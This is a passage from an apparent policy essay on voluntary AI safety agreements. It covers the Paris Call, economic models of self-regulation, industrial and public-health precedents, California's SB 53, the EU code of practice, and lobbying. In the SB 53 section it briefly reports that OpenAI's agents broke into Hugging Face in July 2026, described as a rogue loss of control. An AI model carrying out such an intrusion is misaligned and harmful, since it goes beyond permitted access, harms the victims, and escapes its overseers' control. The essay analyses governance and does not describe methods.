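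For a small state, a missing pledge matters more than the reasons it is missing. Google made no promise in the Paris Call that a Norwegian minister could cite when asking about the risks of Gemini. Google and Meta have agreed in Washington to hire outside auditors, but those auditors will report to the companies' own boards.

### The dispute over the text

Macron argued for the declaration on the grounds that AI is advancing quickly and has already shown "real risks to our collective security", and that governments, companies and researchers have to act together. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* summarises what he thought the participants had agreed: independent public assessments of the most advanced models, faster alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The declaration makes a similar argument, that no state, company or international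 organisation can manage all the risks alone.

Macron made the result sound firmer than the declaration supports. He wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone, although the United States had taken part without signing. He referred to "independent and public" assessments, but under the declaration, developers will support evaluations where appropriate.

According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc adds that it sets no shared limits on risk. In an earlier essay, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had argued for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes safety standards for nuclear power and sends missions to evaluate and inspect. The group predicted that companies would abandon, get round or ignore voluntary principles, and the record since Seoul gives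 that prediction considerable support. However, inspections would need the consent of the countries where the developers are, and the two most important ones have not endorsed even a voluntary text. Supporters of the Paris Call can fairly reply that the agency CeSIA wants was not an available option in November.

In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, a critic pointed to a Canadian case, saying that anyone who wants to know how well the industry's voluntary standards work should "go talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they could achieve without the United States and China.

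The Tumbler Ridge comparison also shows what Canada gave up by negotiating in a group. When its ministers confronted OpenAI on their own in February, they obtained a promise of direct contacts for Canadian police. The Paris Call does not cover when to report a violent user, how a chatbot should answer someone in distress, or sexualised images of real people. Those problems appear in police files and complaints from particular countries. Nine governments found it easier to agree on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which threaten all of them in similar ways. Canada could still raise its own cases with OpenAI separately, but Sierra Leone might struggle to get a meeting.

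Britain has done the most to continue the effort. After the Paris meeting, it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). On 30 November its prime minister proposed the Manchester Compact to do this. The G20 would bring the American and Chinese governments into the discussions, but Finland and the Netherlands are represented there only through the European Union, and Sierra Leone only through the African Union. Norway and Bahrain would need an invitation.

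## Whether voluntary agreements lead to regulation or delay it

Governments tend to present a voluntary agreement as a step towards law. The White House did so in 2023, and supporters of the Seoul pledge expected legislation to follow. But a company may sign to make a law look unnecessary. Economists have studied this possibility since the 1990s, mainly in the case of pollution. Several older agreements in other industries also ran long enough for researchers to measure their effects.

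### Why a company volunteers

Suppose a law would cost a company L. If the company does nothing, the chance of a law is p0, so its expected cost is p0 × L. If it spends V on a voluntary safeguard, the chance falls to p1, and its expected cost becomes V + p1 × L. Volunteering is cheaper when

V < (p0 − p1) × L

With L set at 100, the most a company should spend depends on how far it can lower the chance of a law:

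| Chance of a law if the company does nothing | Chance if it volunteers | Most it should spend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 |

The second company spends little because a law is unlikely anyway, and the third spends just as little because a law is coming regardless of what the company does. A regulatory threat therefore works best when the company believes both that a law is likely and that good behaviour would prevent it.

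This formula is a simplification. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models the choice as a game in which the chance of a law depends on what the public does. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government sets a rule. Firms do nothing when organising is very expensive, because no campaign will come, and may also do nothing when it is very cheap, because satisfying the campaigners in advance would cost too much.

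A government that threatens regulation to get voluntary promises faces a problem whether or not it then regulates. Canada's ministers threatened OpenAI with new rules in February 2026, received a letter of promises and introduced Bill C-34 in June anyway. They had good reasons for the bill, but a company that expects a law even if it cooperates has less reason to cooperate next time. If ministers had dropped the bill in return for the letter, they would have had no way to enforce the promises.

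With several companies, each can leave the effort to the others. Suppose a law would cost each of six companies 100 and a voluntary safeguard would cost each 20. The chance of a law is 0.5 if no company adopts the safeguard, 0.15 if five do and 0.1 if all six do. If five have adopted it, the sixth would spend 20 to reduce its expected cost from the law by 5, so it stays out. If all six reason this way, each faces an expected cost of 50, compared with 30 if all had adopted the safeguard. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that this free-riding makes an agreement less likely, and that a stronger threat of legislation generally leads polluters to agree to larger cuts.

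A joint signing, like the one at the White House in September 2026, reduces free-riding because each company can make its signature depend on the others'. It does little to stop a company from quietly doing less than it promised after signing.

### When heading off a law helps the public

A voluntary measure that heads off a law can leave everyone better off. Suppose a law would be worth 60 to the public, but campaigning for it would cost them 20. The public would gain 40, so it should accept any voluntary measure worth more than 40. If the company offers 45, the public gains 5 compared with campaigning, and the company avoids the stricter law and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues proved a general version of this result, provided that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other's works.

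The result depends on two further assumptions that often fail for AI. Maxwell and colleagues assumed that a firm can't reverse its voluntary measure, for example because it has built cleaner equipment into the factory, and that consumers can see what the firm has done. But an AI company can easily rewrite its safety framework, and by July 2026 reviewers had found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Outsiders also can't see most of what happens inside a lab. If the company in the example promises 45 and delivers 10, the public ends up 30 worse off than if it had campaigned, and it would have to start the campaign again after politicians have moved on to other issues.

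Even when the assumptions hold, the public is only better off than it would have been by lobbying, and lobbying usually favours industry. A few firms can organise more easily than millions of consumers, each of whom would rather leave the work to others. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that such political contests produce weaker pollution rules than would be best for society. The bias could be worse for AI, because some of the people at risk live in countries whose governments AI companies can ignore.

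To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues looked at American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals that were not then regulated. Releases fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. The economists used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat. Factories in states with higher membership released less for the same value of goods. This held after the economists allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects who joins such groups or where members live.

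The fall was voluntary, but it came after Congress required companies in 1986 to report their releases. The reports gave campaigners data they could not have afforded to collect, which probably increased the pressure on polluters. Nobody can compare releases before and after the law, though, because no one had collected the figures earlier. A disclosure law may therefore make voluntary promises work better, even if it doesn't limit what companies do.

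### Promises without outside enforcement

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to preparing for emergencies. But they set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the programme didn't require outside checks. The association could expel members that ignored the rules, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

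The study compared 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of that size in that line of business. Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began. After that, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have cited progress that its programme had not caused.

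Later research found worse results on pollution but fewer accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They found that members' plants emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. In a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

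The two findings may be consistent. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A voluntary programme that spreads good practice can help companies do what already serves their interests. AI companies similarly have their own reasons to stop thieves from stealing a model, but less reason to find out whether it gives dangerous answers in languages such as Khmer.

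Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for members from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and finds that certification had no discernible average effect. A certifier can confirm that a firm has a management system without confirming that the system reduces emissions. Audits under the White House accord, for which companies will hire their own auditors, may likewise fail to reduce risk.

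King and Lenox contrasted the chemical programme with one in the American nuclear industry, where a body run by the operators inspects power stations. That body has twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The operators therefore had reason to take criticism from their peers seriously. Nuclear companies also competed less with one another than chemical companies did, so the threat of a shutdown may not fully explain the difference between the programmes.

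In England, the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in 2011. Food and drink companies and other employers voluntarily chose pledges on diet, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Lansley promised "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018) summarises an evaluation of the policy. Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew from the alcohol talks before the launch because they thought industry's interests were coming first.

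The evaluators tried to estimate what companies would have done without the deal, and few people have made such an estimate for an AI pledge. They compared the actions that companies reported with what those companies were already doing or planning. The deal had probably prompted 26 percent of the actions on food, 15 percent on physical activity, 11 percent on alcohol and 7 percent on health at work. These figures are judgements because no one had recorded what companies were doing before the deal, but some participants confirmed them. One business representative told the evaluators that "99%" of the pledges would be things people were doing anyway.

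The salt pledge came closest to a comparison between two kinds of voluntary agreement. From 2003 to 2010, a government agency set public targets for the food industry and monitored them. The deal gave companies more freedom to set and check their own targets. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) used urine samples to estimate how much salt people ate. Daily intake had been falling each year by 0.20 grams for men and 0.12 grams for women. After 2011, those annual falls slowed to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. The paper estimated that the slowdown had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018.

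That estimate is disputed. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre suggested that progress stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. The first cuts may also have been the easiest, in which case the fall would have slowed under any policy. But the timing fits a loss of pressure, and so does England's next experiment, a levy on sugary drinks. The government announced the levy in March 2016, two years before it would start. According to the Treasury, more than half of manufacturers had cut the sugar in their drinks by the time it started. They knew the levy was coming and could avoid it by changing their drinks.

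### The Christchurch Call

The closest precedent for the Paris Call on AI is the Christchurch Call, an agreement about violent content online that Emmanuel Macron also sponsored. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Macron and Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, launched the agreement, which set out 25 voluntary commitments for governments and technology companies. Ardern had no power over Facebook's headquarters, but she had evidence that no executive would dispute and the support of the leader of a much larger country.

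The companies then improved how they respond to such attacks. They could already use the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to share digital fingerprints of videos, so that other companies could block copies. After 2019 they added an emergency procedure. The NZ Herald compared the Christchurch attack with a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Facebook removed the Christchurch broadcast 12 minutes after it ended, after about 4,000 views. Amazon's Twitch cut off the Buffalo gunman's broadcast within two minutes of the first shots, with 22 people watching. The forum issued its alert within two and a half hours, and its members added 870 images and videos to the shared database in about a day.

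This counts as practice on the four-step scale, and it has lasted. The forum used a similar procedure after an attack in Montreal in June 2026, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). The effect on what people see is less certain. A copy of the Buffalo video on Streamable, a small site outside the agreement, received more than three million views. A Facebook post linking to that copy stayed up for over ten hours. Paul Ash, the official who coordinated the Call, conceded that there was no hard data comparing how widely people had watched the Buffalo video and the earlier one.

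The Call's effects are also hard to separate from those of the laws that governments were passing. Less than three weeks after the attack, Australia made it a crime for platforms to leave such material up, and the EU was already negotiating a rule that would require removal within an hour. Howell (2024), in *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, thought it highly likely that companies would have built the tools without the Call, noting that Google had developed one of the tools the Call promoted. That seems too dismissive of the shared alerts, which need agreement between rivals, but it may well be right about each company's own software.

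The Call's attempt to check whether its signatories had kept their commitments went badly. Its advisory network of more than 50 civil society groups and individuals surveyed governments and companies and wrote reports on them. When the network sent the signatories the finished reports, senior staff in governments and companies objected. Members of the network heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it if it published. A majority voted not to publish the reports, according to the Internet Governance Project (2023), a research group at Georgia Tech that resigned over the affair. That November, the network published a general 20-page evaluation of a selected sample of signatories.

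The groups gave in because they valued their access, which only the signatories could grant. The same could happen to the outside evaluators that AI companies now invite, if companies stop inviting evaluators who write critical reports. A legal right to information would protect evaluators from this pressure better than a promise of cooperation.

In July 2024 New Zealand's new government stopped funding the Christchurch Call, which became a nonprofit funded by charities and by companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the change, partly because companies that pay have a stake in the result. But the Call now depends on money from some of the companies it is supposed to hold to their commitments.

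### How California turned a promise into a duty

In the Seoul pledge of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later California made this a legal duty. Legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but reported inconsistently. Without the pledge, opponents of the law could more easily have argued that nobody knew how to write such a framework.

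California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" in their report. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their recommendations to expand a new bill, SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

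Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and it may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that a company can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework. In 2024, a company that broke a promise to hold back a dangerous model risked only criticism.

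The duty is still fairly weak. The full rules apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so one violation could cost a company at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The companies that dropped their commitments to pause could therefore have done so lawfully under these rules.

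Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill in the weeks before it passed, after lobbying by the technology industry. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars, removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They also decided that the public would not see companies' risk assessments of models used only internally, and that the state's emergency office would receive confidential summaries instead.

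Some of those changes mattered within a year. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not cover the incident, probably because the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. SB 1047 had a broader definition and might well have covered the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener considered the narrower approach a mistake.

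So the voluntary pledge helped California to legislate but may also have limited what the law requires. Companies accepted a duty to publish documents that most of them already published, and the law requires little else. In the formula, their promises had reduced L, because a company that already has a framework loses little when the law requires one. This makes a law easier to pass, but legislators who want anything beyond the existing promises must still fight for it. In August 2025, OpenAI had suggested to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

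New York and Illinois have since followed California in enacting laws on frontier models that cover safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom had presented California's law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. States that copy it would also adopt its narrow definition of an incident unless they broaden it.

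### The EU code and Meta's refusal

The European Union passed its AI Act before asking companies to sign a voluntary code. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, but describes many of these duties only in broad terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, with detailed steps for meeting them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. The safety chapter covers largely the same topics as the Seoul pledge, but adds reports to the EU's AI Office and independent evaluation.

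OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Refusing to sign, as Meta did, has milder consequences than breaking a law, but a developer that refuses must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission by other means that it does so. Companies that refuse to sign the Paris Call have no such obligation to explain themselves. A developer that doesn't sign can also expect more requests for information from the Commission, while signatories get a clearer idea of what the Commission will accept. The act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue for breaches of these duties.

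Kaplan's complaint has some force in principle. If a voluntary code requires more than the law does and regulators treat it as the normal way to comply, officials and experts have in effect made rules that no parliament voted on. This affects small developers most, because they can't afford to design their own method of compliance. But Meta is a large company, and its lawyers can argue that a different method satisfies the act. Its refusal would be more persuasive if it published the method it uses instead.

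### How much evidence should come before a rule

Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which he said did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do, started a wider argument about evidence. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science* by Bommasani and colleagues (2025), sets out how evidence should guide rules. Several of them had also worked on the report for Newsom. They accept that the evidence on many AI risks is incomplete, and they want policy to help produce more. They say governments should encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for faults.

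In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that a high standard of proof favours inaction. Some harms, like an offensive image, are easy to document. Others are new, spread thinly over many people or visible only inside a company, so a government that waits for proof will neglect them. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both tried to postpone regulation by calling for more research. The researchers therefore propose 15 regulatory goals to help find and study risks. They found that seven jurisdictions, including Britain, Canada and the EU, had substantial room to adopt more of them.

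Both sides would make companies reveal more, and neither thinks a government needs proof of catastrophe before it asks for information. They disagree mostly about stricter rules, such as requiring approval before release, and about what to do while the evidence is still missing. For example, tests so far might give conflicting results on whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. If the government waits and the danger is real, people may die before the evidence is clear. Blocking the model would deprive patients and researchers of a useful tool, perhaps for years, if the danger is not real, and the lost benefits would be impossible to demonstrate.

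Whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late depends on which mistake the government can correct. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, though rules often outlast the reasons for them, and companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule to keep out cheaper rivals. No one can recall a model that people have downloaded. This is a good reason to act earlier on the gravest risks than on ordinary ones. It is less useful for deciding when to regulate a chatbot that flatters its users, because early rules could easily target the wrong feature.

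The case for compulsory disclosure is much easier to make, because it doesn't depend on who is right about the danger. Companies hold most of the evidence, so a government that demands proof of danger before regulating, but leaves disclosure voluntary, lets those companies decide when the proof exists. California's SB 53 was meant to fix this, but its definition of an incident is too narrow, covering loss of control only when it causes death or injury. This excludes near misses, which are the most useful evidence about a disaster that has not happened yet and would have let the state learn with the least harm.

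### Lobbying and the movement of staff

AI companies also use evidence and access to persuade governments. In 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials not to class its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that would have brought strict duties. At the time, its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. The company could sincerely have wanted some rules and opposed these, but a minister who had heard only the public statements would have misjudged its position.

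Companies were also closely involved in the American testing order of June 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic met officials while the government was developing it, according to Quartz, and Sam Altman said afterwards that the order "gets the balance right". The final order had a shorter access period than earlier drafts, though nothing public shows that the companies asked for this. Officials need technical advice from the people who build the models, but they could get it with less risk if they published who had asked for what.

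The largest sums now go into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier models, who was running for Congress. Even if such a campaign fails, it can influence other legislators, who may fear being targeted next. In terms of the formula, campaign spending is another way to lower the chance of a law, and it may cost a company less than a safeguard. The industry is divided, however, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports AI regulation.

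People also move between government and AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. The official who vetted such appointments at the time told him not to lobby the government for either company until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak's former chief of staff, Lord Booth-Smith, spoke for Anthropic before the Business Committee in October. George Osborne, a former finance minister, leads OpenAI's work with individual countries.

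Those three had left government before they joined. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, still chaired ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, when Anthropic gave him a global lobbying role. He intended to keep the chair. In its letter of 4 September to the AI minister, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information, even by accident. It also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions.

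Few people understand both government and frontier AI, and a ban on later jobs in industry would make it harder for the AI Security Institute to recruit. But even without bribes, officials who expect to work in the industry may come to see its problems as the important ones. Officials also answer calls from former colleagues faster than calls from strangers. Waiting periods between government and industry jobs address the problem of preferential access, but do little to stop the prospect of an industry job from influencing officials.

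There is little research on regulatory capture in AI, and most of it relies on informed opinion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems politicians think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Interviews can identify these channels but can't measure how much any of them changed a law.

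California's list of late amendments is firmer evidence, because it records what a bill contained before and after the lobbying. Legislators elsewhere could publish similar lists that also name who proposed each change. With voluntary agreements, outsiders seldom see the earlier drafts. If a government asked for a duty to report incidents and a company's lawyers reduced it to a statement that reporting is valuable, the public would see only the final wording.
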